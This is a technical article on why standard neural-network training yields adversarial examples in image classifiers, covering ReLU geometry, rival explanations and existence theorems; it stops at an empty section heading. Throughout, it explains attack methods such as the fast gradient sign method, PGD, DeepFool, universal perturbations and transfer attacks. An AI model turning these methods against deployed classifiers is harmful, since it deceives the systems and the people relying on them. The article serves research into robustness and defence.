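# Why Standard Training Produces Adversarial Examples: Existence Theorems, ReLU Networks and Rival Explanations

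## Adversarial examples, standard training and ReLU networks

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a classifier mislabel it without changing its true class. For example, a neural network that labels a photograph correctly may label it an ostrich after its pixels are altered too slightly for a person to see. Researchers have known of this effect in image networks since 2013, and it appears in nearly every network trained in the standard way. They still disagree about why standard training produces it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) calls the origins of the phenomenon "mysterious".

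### Scores, distances and the decision boundary

A network takes an image as a list $x$ of $d$ numbers. In CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, $d$ is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, and each number is scaled to between 0 and 1. With two classes, a classifier computes a single score $f(x)$ and predicts class +1 if the score is positive and class −1 if it is negative. With more classes, it computes one score per class and predicts the class with the largest score, and $f$ is then the difference between two of those scores. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the prediction switches, which with two classes is where $f(x) = 0$.

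The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. In high dimension, the two can differ greatly. The usual l-infinity limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. If all 3,072 coordinates change by that much, the l2 norm of the perturbation is about 1.74, or 55 times its l-infinity norm.

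Most of the networks in this literature use the ReLU, the function $\max(0, z)$, which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies the ReLU. A depth-2 network then adds up the results with a second set of weights, $f(x) = \sum_j v_j \max(0, w_j \cdot x + b_j)$, sometimes with a further constant at the end. Deeper networks repeat the step. Two units and two inputs are enough to see what follows:

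$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2) - 1$$

| Active units | Where | Score | Piece of the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | $x_1 > 0$, $x_2 > 0$ | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) |
| first only | $x_1 > 0$, $x_2 \le 0$ | $x_1 - 1$ | a ray straight down from (1, 0) |
| second only | $x_1 \le 0$, $x_2 > 0$ | $x_2 - 1$ | a ray going left from (0, 1) |
| neither | $x_1 \le 0$, $x_2 \le 0$ | −1 | none |

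Each row is a linear region, a set of inputs on which the same units are active and the score is a single affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant). The decision boundary is made of straight pieces that join where a unit switches on or off. Real networks have the same structure, but with a huge number of regions.

The example also shows the difference between the output margin and the distance to the decision boundary. The output margin is how far the score lies on the correct side of zero. At the point (1, 1), with true class +1, the score is 1, so the output margin is also 1. The distance from (1, 1) to the boundary is about 0.71 in l2 and 0.5 in l-infinity. Multiplying the whole function by ten raises the output margin to 10 but doesn't move the boundary. A network can therefore classify an input with high confidence even when the input is very close to the boundary.

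### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training adjusts the weights by gradient descent to lower the average loss on unmodified training examples. A typical loss for two classes is $\log(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$, where $y$ is the true class, +1 or −1, and $f(x)$ is the network's score. The loss is small when the score is large in magnitude and has the same sign as $y$. This objective depends only on the network's output at the training points, so it does not directly penalize a decision boundary that runs close to them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this point early. They added that a network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can represent functions that resist small perturbations, so the question is why training does not find them.

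Adversarial training changes the objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\varepsilon$ for the largest perturbation size allowed. The inner maximization searches for the most damaging perturbation of each example, and the outer minimization fits the network to the perturbed examples. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and pulls the input back inside the allowed range after each step. Their drawing shows that a straight line can separate two sets of points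 and still cut through the small squares around them, while a boundary that avoids the squares has to bend much more. Consistent with this, they found that very small networks trained against PGD always predicted the same class, though the same networks could fit the data well under standard training.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation of a given size. Any measured figure is an upper bound, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, because a better attack may succeed on some of the inputs where known attacks failed. The usual test is AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attack methods.

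### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, expected a network that generalizes well to tolerate small changes, because a tiny change to an image does not alter what it depicts. To test this, they took an image $x$ and a wrong label and searched for the shortest perturbation (in l2) that made the network output that label while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. The exact problem is hard, so they used L-BFGS, a standard numerical optimizer, to minimize the sum of a term for the perturbation's length and a term for the loss on the wrong label.

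The search succeeded on every sample they tried. They ran it on small networks for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), AlexNet (then the leading network for the ImageNet photograph collection), and a network that had about a billion parameters and was trained on YouTube images. For 64 AlexNet images, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

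Szegedy and colleagues also found adversarial examples for their linear digit classifiers and for networks with sigmoid units, a smooth S-shaped alternative to the ReLU. The ReLU therefore can't be the only cause, although it may make the problem worse or just easier to analyze. They guessed, without pursuing the idea further, that adversarial inputs might be so improbable that test sets never contain them, yet lie close to every image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number.

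### What an explanation has to cover

Nearly every input to a network with standard training is vulnerable to adversarial perturbation. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust accuracy, includes one such network for comparison, a WideResNet-28-10 (a common convolutional design). It classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its accuracy falls to 0.0% under adversarial perturbations of l-infinity size 8/255.

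Adversarial perturbations look like noise, but random noise of the same size causes almost no errors. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments on digit images, perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel reduced one sigmoid network's accuracy on its training set from 100% to 0%. Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in that network. The directions that cause errors must therefore be rare, even though every input has some.

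Adversarial examples also take little computation to find. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which computes one gradient of the loss and moves every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. It produced an error rate of 87.15% on a CIFAR-10 network. In a recent benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. One step succeeded on only 49.2% of images, while ten smaller steps succeeded on 99.6%. One gradient is therefore often enough to find an error, but a theory implying that it always is would be wrong.

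Adversarial examples often transfer between networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into disjoint halves and trained a network on each. Perturbations computed for one network and scaled up to size 0.1 caused a 43% error rate in the other, against 2.7% for random noise of the same size. At their original size of about 0.06, they caused only 5.9%. Transfer is less consistent between dissimilar architectures. Wang and colleagues found that a plain ten-step attack on ResNet-50 also fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 36.5% of images, but fooled a vision transformer on only 7.5%. An attack designed for transfer raised those figures to 84.6% and 46.3%. This partial transfer is evidence against attributing adversarial examples either to a flaw peculiar to one set of weights, which would not transfer at all, or to a flaw common to all networks, which should transfer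 better.

Finally, one perturbation can work on many inputs. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) went through 10,000 ImageNet training images in turn. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change an image's label, they added the smallest change that did, then shrank the total back to the allowed size. They computed one perturbation for each of six networks, with an l-infinity size of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and each changed the label of between 78% and 94% of validation images. The directions in which small changes alter the label must therefore have a lot in common across images. The perturbation for VGG-19 also changed the label of more than half the images on each of the other five networks.

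### Where matters stood in 2026

Adversarial training makes networks much more robust, but even the best ones still fail on about a quarter of test images under attack. The top entry on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It reaches 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% robust accuracy, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. The original method of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy on the leaderboard. MeanSparse, a variant that adds an operation to the top network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that operation lowers its score to 73.10%.

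Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from this leaderboard, none published after 2024, and found that they were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images than undefended networks of the same or a closely related design.

### Three meanings of "guaranteed to exist"

Mathematicians have proved many theorems to the effect that adversarial examples must exist, and these are not all about the same thing.

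Some existence theorems cover every classifier, however it was obtained, but only on data with certain properties. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) studies points on two concentric spheres and derives an upper bound on the average distance to the nearest error that depends only on the test error, whatever the model. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a related result for points in a cube, such as images, provided that no class is too concentrated. That guarantee becomes vacuous for l-infinity perturbations in high dimensions.

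Other theorems cover most networks with random weights, such as networks before training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) proves that for random convolutional ReLU networks of fixed depth, with high probability, there is a perturbation much shorter than the input that flips the sign of the score.

A smaller group of theorems covers the networks that training produces. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, objected that trained networks are not random, so results for random weights may not hold after training. They described datasets that some depth-2 ReLU network classifies robustly. They proved that once gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) fits such a dataset, it still converges to a network that small perturbations fool.

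Only this last kind of guarantee directly addresses why *standard* training produces adversarial examples. A theorem about every classifier also applies to adversarially trained networks, so it cannot by itself explain the gap between 0.0% and 73.71% on the same test images. A theorem about random weights needs a further argument that training does not remove the weakness.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

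A theorem holds for any network that meets its assumptions, but real networks may not meet them. The main result of Vardi and colleagues requires fewer training examples than input dimensions, which rules out the full CIFAR-10 training set, with its 50,000 images and 3,072 dimensions. They extend the result to larger datasets, but only if few examples sit exactly at the smallest output margin.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks on different data and attacked each with the fast gradient sign method. The error rate was 89.4% after standard training, 17.9% after training on adversarial examples, and 86.2% after training on random noise with the same l-infinity size. Since the size was the same, the direction of the training perturbations made the difference. But the finding is tied to the attack they used. Mądry and colleagues later trained networks on one-step examples with a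 large perturbation size and found no robustness against PGD, a multi-step attack.

Measurements can be made on trained networks, including large ones that no theorem covers, but they may show only correlation. Salvatore and colleagues found across 18 networks that robust accuracy is lower when the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class has a higher dimension. This fits their view that the high dimension causes the vulnerability, but a similar correlation would appear if adversarial training separately lowered the dimension and raised the robustness.

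## Why a piecewise-linear score is easy to reverse

Inside a linear region, a ReLU network's score is affine, so the distance from an input to the decision boundary depends only on the score and its gradient. If the gradient is large relative to the score, a short step is enough to reverse the prediction, provided the gradient doesn't change much along the way.

### The distance formula

Write $g = \nabla f(x)$ for the gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes with each input coordinate. For any perturbation $\delta$ that stays inside the region,

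$$f(x + \delta) = f(x) + g \cdot \delta$$

To reach the boundary, $\delta$ has to satisfy $g \cdot \delta = -f(x)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of $g \cdot \delta$ is at most $\|g\|_2 \|\delta\|_2$, so the shortest perturbation in l2 has length

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|g\|_2}$$

and points straight along the gradient. In the l-infinity norm, each coordinate can contribute at most $|g_i|$ times the largest allowed change. The relevant quantity is therefore the gradient's l1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries):

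$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|g\|_1}$$

This perturbation moves every coordinate by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of $g_i$.

At the point (1, 1), the two-unit network from the previous section has score 1 and gradient (1, 1). The formulas therefore give $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ and $1/2$, the same distances as in that section. With more than two classes, the same calculation applies to the score difference for each wrong class, and the smallest result is the distance to use.

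### Many small changes add up

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, and each weight is +1 or −1. An attacker may change each number by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. If the attacker changes every number by the full amount, and each change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 3,072 × 0.031, or about 96. If the signs are random instead, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about $\sqrt{3072}$ × 0.031, or 1.7. The two perturbations have the same size in both l2 and l-infinity.

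The change of 96 should be compared with how much the score varies between natural images. If pixels were independent with a standard deviation of 0.25, the score's standard deviation would be $\sqrt{3072}$ × 0.25, or about 14. The aligned change would then move the score by about seven standard deviations, and the random one by about an eighth of a standard deviation. Trained networks show a similar contrast between adversarial perturbations and random noise.

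But pixels in real images are strongly correlated. Correlation has no effect on the 96 or the 1.7, which depend only on the weights and the perturbation. It does affect the natural spread, and it can push it either way:

| Pixels | Weights | Natural spread of the score | Aligned change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent | any signs | 14 | 7 |
| perfectly correlated | all +1 | 768 | 0.125 |
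| perfectly correlated | half +1, half −1 | 0 | unlimited |

Real images lie somewhere between these extremes, though far from independence. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that the images in a CIFAR-10 class have an effective dimension of about 10, out of 3,072, using the participation ratio, which roughly counts the directions that carry much of the variance. If the weights follow those few directions, the score may vary so much between natural images that a change of 8/255 per pixel hardly matters. If the weights lie mostly along directions in which images barely vary, the score is even easier to reverse than in the independent case. The arithmetic explains why an aligned change has 55 times the effect of a random one, but it isn't enough to tell whether the aligned change will reverse a real score.

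### The linearity hypothesis and the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to explain adversarial examples. If a linear score has $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, changing each input by $\varepsilon$ can shift the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even if $\varepsilon$ stays the same. They hypothesized that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas others had earlier speculated that extreme nonlinearity was the cause. On their account, the vulnerability comes from making networks easy to train. Designers choose ReLUs because near-linear units are easier to optimize, and they tune even sigmoid networks to operate mostly in their near-linear range.

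The hypothesis led them to the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

For the two-class loss given earlier, the gradient of $L$ is a positive multiple of $-y \nabla f(x)$. The method therefore moves the input in the same direction as the l-infinity formula, with a step size chosen in advance.

For a linear classifier, this is the most damaging perturbation of its size. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% for a logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s, and to 99.9% for a linear classifier of all ten digits. Against a perturbation of the same size, a deep maxout network, which is also piecewise linear, did slightly better, with an error rate of 89.4%, but its average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, although the digit stays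 readable. In one ImageNet example, a change of 0.007 per pixel was enough to fool GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time.

They also traced the ten class scores while moving one digit image along the attack direction. The scores were visibly piecewise linear, and the wrong predictions held over wide ranges of $\varepsilon$. Such wide ranges are hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples are scattered through space like rational numbers. They used linearity to explain transfer too, arguing that if two networks learn similar weights from the same task, a perturbation aligned with one network's weights is roughly aligned with the other's. When the maxout network and a linear classifier both mislabeled an adversarial digit made for the maxout network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network, whose units respond only near particular points, the figure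 was 54.3%.

The first-order argument remains a standard starting point, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general text on deep learning theory, introduces adversarial examples with it. But a successful one-step attack is only weak evidence for the hypothesis. The attack works whenever the score falls far enough between the start and the end of the step, which can happen even if the function bends a fair amount in between.

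### When the step leaves the linear region

In a depth-2 network, the gradient is the sum of $v_j w_j$ over the active units. When a perturbation moves the input across the boundary where unit $k$ switches on, $v_k w_k$ joins the sum, and it drops out when the unit switches off. The gradient jumps at each switch, though the score stays continuous. In a deeper network, one switch changes the contribution of every path through the unit. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) cites a result of Montúfar and colleagues that the number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth, so a deep network has many of these boundaries.

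The formula can be wrong when a unit switches off partway through the step. In the two-unit network, the score at (3, 0.1) is 2.1 and the gradient is (1, 1), so the formula gives an l2 distance of 1.48. A step of that length against the gradient leads to (1.95, −0.95). But the second unit switches off when $x_2$ falls below zero, and lowering $x_2$ further has no effect, so the score ends at 0.95 rather than 0. The nearest boundary point is (1, 0), at a distance of 2.00, so the estimate is about a quarter too short.

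An attacker can compute the gradient again and continue. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) apply the distance formula, take the step, and repeat from the new point until the class changes. In the example, the second step goes straight left to (1, −0.95), and the whole perturbation is 2.26 long, a little more than the shortest possible. On six networks, their perturbations were between 3.5 and 25 times shorter in l2 than those of the fast gradient sign method. The comparison somewhat favors DeepFool, because the sign method does not aim for a small l2 length and they gave it one $\varepsilon$ per network, large enough to fool 90% of the images. Still, they noted that on some datasets a single step could not fool every image, however large they made it.

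Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, worked out when the formula is exact. Each hidden unit's input is also affine inside the region, so the same formula gives the distance to where that unit switches. The smallest of these distances is the distance to the region's edge. If the estimated distance to the decision boundary is no larger than this, the estimate is exact. Otherwise, the distance to the edge is only a lower bound on the size of a successful perturbation. They found that the regions of normally trained networks are too small for meaningful guarantees. When they added a training penalty that pushed both the edges and the decision boundary away from the data, they could compute the exact smallest perturbation for up to 99% of test points, depending on the dataset.

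Crossing many edges need not ruin the estimate, because the gradient may change little at each one. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, state the condition as an inequality: the error of the linear estimate is at most the length of the step times the largest change in the gradient within that distance. Suppose that, within reach of $x$, the gradient never differs from $g$ by more than a fraction $\rho < 1$ of its length. Then the true l2 distance to the boundary satisfies

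$$\frac{|f(x)|}{(1 + \rho)\|g\|_2} \;\le\; \text{distance} \;\le\; \frac{|f(x)|}{(1 - \rho)\|g\|_2}$$

If the gradient can change by up to half its length, for example, the true distance is between 2/3 and 2 times the estimate. If it can change by its whole length or more, there is no upper bound. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the gradient is stable enough in random networks of fixed depth, but leave trained networks as an open question.

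*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm that finds every point along a line where a network's slope changes. Sotoudeh and Thakur ran it on trained networks, along lines from test images to adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method. The two ends were many linear regions apart. In one set of standard networks, the attack direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions as a random direction did. The gradient along the way differed from the gradient at the image by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that this falsified the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation. They also found that networks trained for robustness had as few as one-fifth as many regions along such lines, whereas one would expect more regions if linearity were the whole problem.

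This does refute the strict version of the hypothesis, in which an image and its adversarial example share a linear region, and a gradient change of 250% also rules out the bound above. But that bound is a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. The change in the score along a perturbation is

$$f(x + \delta) - f(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla f(x + t\delta) \cdot \delta \; dt$$

so only the part of the gradient that lies along $\delta$ matters. In 3,072 dimensions, the gradient can change enormously in other directions while the slope along the step keeps its sign.

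Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, found strong evidence that the first-order effect dominates for small perturbations. They trained networks of one architecture on CIFAR-10, varying the method and strength of regularization, and attacked them with multi-step PGD. The average gradient norm almost determined a network's vulnerability, whichever method had produced the network. Penalizing the gradient gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as adversarial training. But their attack limit was only 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255. The first-order estimate gets worse as perturbations grow, because curvature matters more. The gap between one-step and ten-step attacks at 16/255 on ImageNet showed this clearly.

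### Changing a few coordinates by a lot

In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) instead accept that the perturbation will cross many regions and follow it through all of them. They measure a perturbation by the number of coordinates it changes and allow those coordinates to take any real value. They also aim to reach any class the attacker chooses, which is harder than the usual task.

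The argument starts with hyperplanes rather than networks. Twenty hyperplanes can cut a high-dimensional space into about a million cells, one for each pattern of 20 signs. If one moves far enough in a fixed direction, the direction alone determines which side of each hyperplane one ends up on. One can therefore reach a given cell by changing only a few coordinates if some direction in those coordinates has the right 20 signs. Any two coordinates span a plane of directions, and that plane passes through 40 sign patterns. With 250 coordinates, there are 31,125 pairs, which together pass through about 1.2 million patterns, counting repeats. Because of these repeats, the pairs covered about 35% of the roughly one million possible patterns in an experiment with random hyperplanes. The coverage rises quickly toward 100% as the number of coordinates grows, so with enough coordinates, changing two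 is usually enough to get from any cell to any other.

For a ReLU network with $m$ classes, the construction goes as follows:

1. Take the input $x$ and any input $y$ that the network assigns to the target class. Moving in a straight line from $x$ to $y$ makes the $m$ class scores trace a path made of straight pieces.
2. Return to $x$ and freeze all but $m$ of its coordinates. Inside a linear region, an $m \times m$ matrix turns changes in these coordinates into changes in the $m$ scores. Invert the matrix to find the change that moves the scores along the path.
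3. When a unit switches, the matrix changes. Invert the new one and continue until the scores equal those of $y$.

The same $m$ coordinates change throughout, so the count does not grow with the number of regions the input passes through. However, the new region's matrix may send the input straight back across the boundary it has just crossed. Changing one more coordinate gives enough freedom to avoid this, which brings the total to $m + 1$.

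For ten digits, the predicted number of pixels to change is 11. Shamir and colleagues tested this on a small ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST to 95.72% test accuracy. By changing the same 11 of 784 pixels in different ways, they turned a 7 into every other digit, with scores that matched those of the target image. They found no such examples with 10 pixels.

This result shows how little a piecewise-linear function can constrain its inputs, but it concerns a different kind of perturbation from most of this literature. The required pixel values may lie far outside the range of a real image. Reusing the same coordinates also fails for l2 and l-infinity, where many small moves can add up to a large one. Shamir and colleagues couldn't rule out that the procedure sometimes takes ever smaller steps and never reaches its target. Their analysis implies that adversarial training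 doesn't affect whether these examples exist, so it can't explain why adversarial training makes such a difference at 8/255.

### Is linearity enough?

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected that the growth of $\varepsilon m n$ proves little, because the score $w \cdot x$ can also grow with the number of inputs. To test this, they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the hyperplane that leaves the widest gap between two classes, on each version. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling 99% of test digits took an l2 perturbation of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, even though the large images had about fifty times as many pixels.

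They also built a high-dimensional linear problem with no adversarial examples. In images of 100 × 100 pixels, the left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. This classifier is robust by the distance formula. With weights of 1 on the 5,000 right-hand pixels and the threshold at mid-gray, the score of a white image is 2,500 and the l1 norm of the gradient is 5,000, so reaching the boundary means changing all of those pixels by 0.5. The right half is then gray, and a person would also place the image halfway between the classes.

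Linearity in high dimension is therefore not sufficient. High dimension does, however, allow a classifier to be accurate using differences smaller than the perturbation. Suppose pixels are independent with a standard deviation of 0.25, and each averages 0.51 in one class and 0.49 in the other. Adding up 12 such pixels classifies about 56% of images correctly. Adding up 3,072 puts the average score about 31 from the decision threshold, with a standard deviation of 14, and classifies nearly 99% correctly. Yet a change of 8/255 (about 0.031) per pixel shifts that score by 96 and reverses almost every prediction. Both the 31 and the 96 grow in proportion to the number of pixels, so their ratio depends only on the 0.01 by which each pixel's average differs from the midpoint and the 0.031 perturbation, as Tanay and Griffin argued.

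The results for trained convolutional networks are less reassuring than those for the linear SVM. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that the usual random initialization makes weights shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the effect of an aligned change should grow like $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$. They then enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but gradient norms grew like $\sqrt{n}$ and vulnerability rose with them. Strong adversarial training removed this growth.

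Copying pixels adds no information to an image, but it adds directions in which the data never vary, namely the differences between copies of the same pixel. A regularized linear SVM puts no weight on these directions. A network starts with random weights on them, and standard training does little to remove them. This is probably why the two enlargement experiments gave different results, and it suggests the mechanism that Tanay and Griffin proposed instead of linearity.

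### Boundary tilting

Take two classes in the plane, one centered at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0). Let $x_2$ vary very little, with a standard deviation of 0.001, and ignore the variation in $x_1$. Compare two linear classifiers:

| Score | Scores in class +1 | l2 distance from (1, 0) to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1 + 100 x_2$ | 1 ± 0.1 | 0.01 |

Both classifiers label essentially every example correctly. But the gradient of the tilted classifier is (1, 100), so its boundary is 100 times closer to the data. The perturbation that reaches it is about (−0.0001, −0.01). This barely changes the informative coordinate but moves $x_2$ by ten standard deviations, to a place where data never occur, so ordinary test examples can't reveal the problem. In two dimensions, random noise of size 0.01 would also cross the boundary quite often, but in thousands of dimensions it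 would rarely point in that direction.

Tanay and Griffin derived how many labels such a tilt changes when the data are normally distributed. If the variance is 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other, turning the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data. By the distance formula, the same turn reduces a typical point's distance from the boundary to about a sixth of what it was. As the smaller variance approaches zero, the boundary can come arbitrarily close to a typical point without reducing accuracy.

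This shows that tilting is possible, but not that training causes it. Tanay and Griffin attributed tilting to overfitting. In the half-black, half-white problem, they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so a classifier could get every image right only by memorizing the noise. A regularized SVM left most of the resulting errors uncorrected, and its weight vector stayed within about 3° of the direction that joins the class averages. An unregularized SVM fitted every training image, and its weight vector turned 87° away from that direction. The adversarial perturbations against it were barely visible and looked like noise, as they do for deep networks. On the MNIST 3s and 7s, the angle rose from about 4° to 83° as they weakened the regularization.

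However, one of their own results suggests that overfitting isn't necessary. When they rescaled the MNIST data so that every direction had equal variance before training, the SVM put huge weights on directions with almost no variance in the original images, and perturbations of around $10^{-18}$ were enough to fool it. Its test error was 1.5%, lower than the 2.7% in the enlargement experiment. Similarly, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that continuing to train convolutional networks improved their test accuracy but made them much less robust. Overfitting also doesn't easily explain transfer, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued, since there is no obvious reason for models that overfit different training sets to make the same mistakes.

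There is more evidence for the tilt than for the overfitting. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) reports that perturbed images stay closer to the image manifold, the thin set on which natural images lie, when the network was trained adversarially, and closer still when that training used a stronger attack. The paper conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir and Melamed, 2021) proposes a curved version of the tilt for deep networks. In this model, training first pulls the boundary very close to the whole image manifold, then slowly forms shallow dimples that put each training example on the correct side. An adversarial perturbation then only has to move an image off the manifold by the depth of a dimple, which would explain why the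 perturbation is so small and why it looks like noise rather than like the other class.

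## Theorems about the data and the size of the model

Some guarantees start from the geometry of high-dimensional data, or from the number of parameters, training examples or computing steps. They do not require knowing how a network computes its score.

### Concentration on a sphere

The squared coordinates of a point chosen at random on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. In high dimension, each coordinate is close to normally distributed with that standard deviation. For $d = 3{,}072$, the standard deviation is 0.018, so 98% of the surface lies within 0.042 of the equatorial plane, whichever point one picks as the north pole. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

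Suppose that a classifier mislabels 1% of the sphere, and that all the errors sit in a cap around the north pole. A normal variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the rim of the cap is at height $2.33/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.042$, close to the equator. Every point in the northern hemisphere is in the cap or at most about 0.042 from its rim, so half of all points are no farther from an error than about 4% of the sphere's radius.

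A cap is the best arrangement the classifier could have. By the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, a cap has fewer points within any given distance than any other set of the same size, so scattering the errors only brings them closer to more points. Whatever the classifier, the share of points within distance $t$ of an error is at least about

$$\Phi(t\sqrt{d} - z)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and $z$ is 2.33 for an error rate of 1%. Doubling the distance to 0.084 covers 99% of the sphere. Better accuracy helps only slowly. With an error rate of one in a million, $z$ is 4.75, and half of all points are still within 0.086 of an error. But if the classifier makes no errors at all, there is no guarantee.

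A CIFAR-10 image with a root-mean-square brightness of one half has an l2 length of about 28, and 4% of that is about 1.2. Changing every pixel by 8/255 moves the image farther, by 1.74. So if natural images were spread out like points on a sphere, a 1% error rate would be enough to explain adversarial examples in the l2 norm.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), using data whose geometry is exact. One class is a sphere of radius 1 and the other a sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. A classifier can separate them perfectly by comparing a point's length with a threshold between the two radii. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran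 PGD from random points on the inner sphere, keeping the perturbed points on that sphere so that the true class could not change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

Their theorem uses the cap argument to show that the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order $z/\sqrt{d}$. They measured error rates and distances for three architectures at many stages of training, and the distances were all close to this limit. The networks were therefore about as robust on this dataset as their error rates allowed, so explaining their adversarial examples only requires explaining why they made any errors.

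In a second experiment, Gilmer and colleagues built a network with quadratic units whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid. The network makes no errors if each of its 500 coefficients lies between 0.59 and 1. It learned a perfect solution from unlimited training data. With a million examples, most of the coefficients ended up outside that range, but the estimated error rate was still $10^{-11}$ or less because coefficients that were too large and too small nearly always canceled out. They also started a network from a perfect solution and continued standard training. The average loss kept falling, but after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples. Standard training created these errors because it could lower the average loss by misclassifying extremely rare points.

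Some other methods also fail on this dataset because of its high dimension. Points on the outer sphere are usually closer to points on the inner sphere (about 1.64 away) than to each other (about 1.84), so a nearest-neighbor classifier mislabels them. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018), however, describes a method that produces a nearly perfect robust classifier from the eigenvectors of a graph of the data.

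The limit is much less informative about real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set by cutting off 1% of the data along the direction in which the digits vary most. The average distance to this set was 6.59, compared with 1.3 to the errors of an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%. The geometry of MNIST allows at least five times as much robustness at a similar error rate, so something other than concentration must account for the difference.

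### Beyond the sphere

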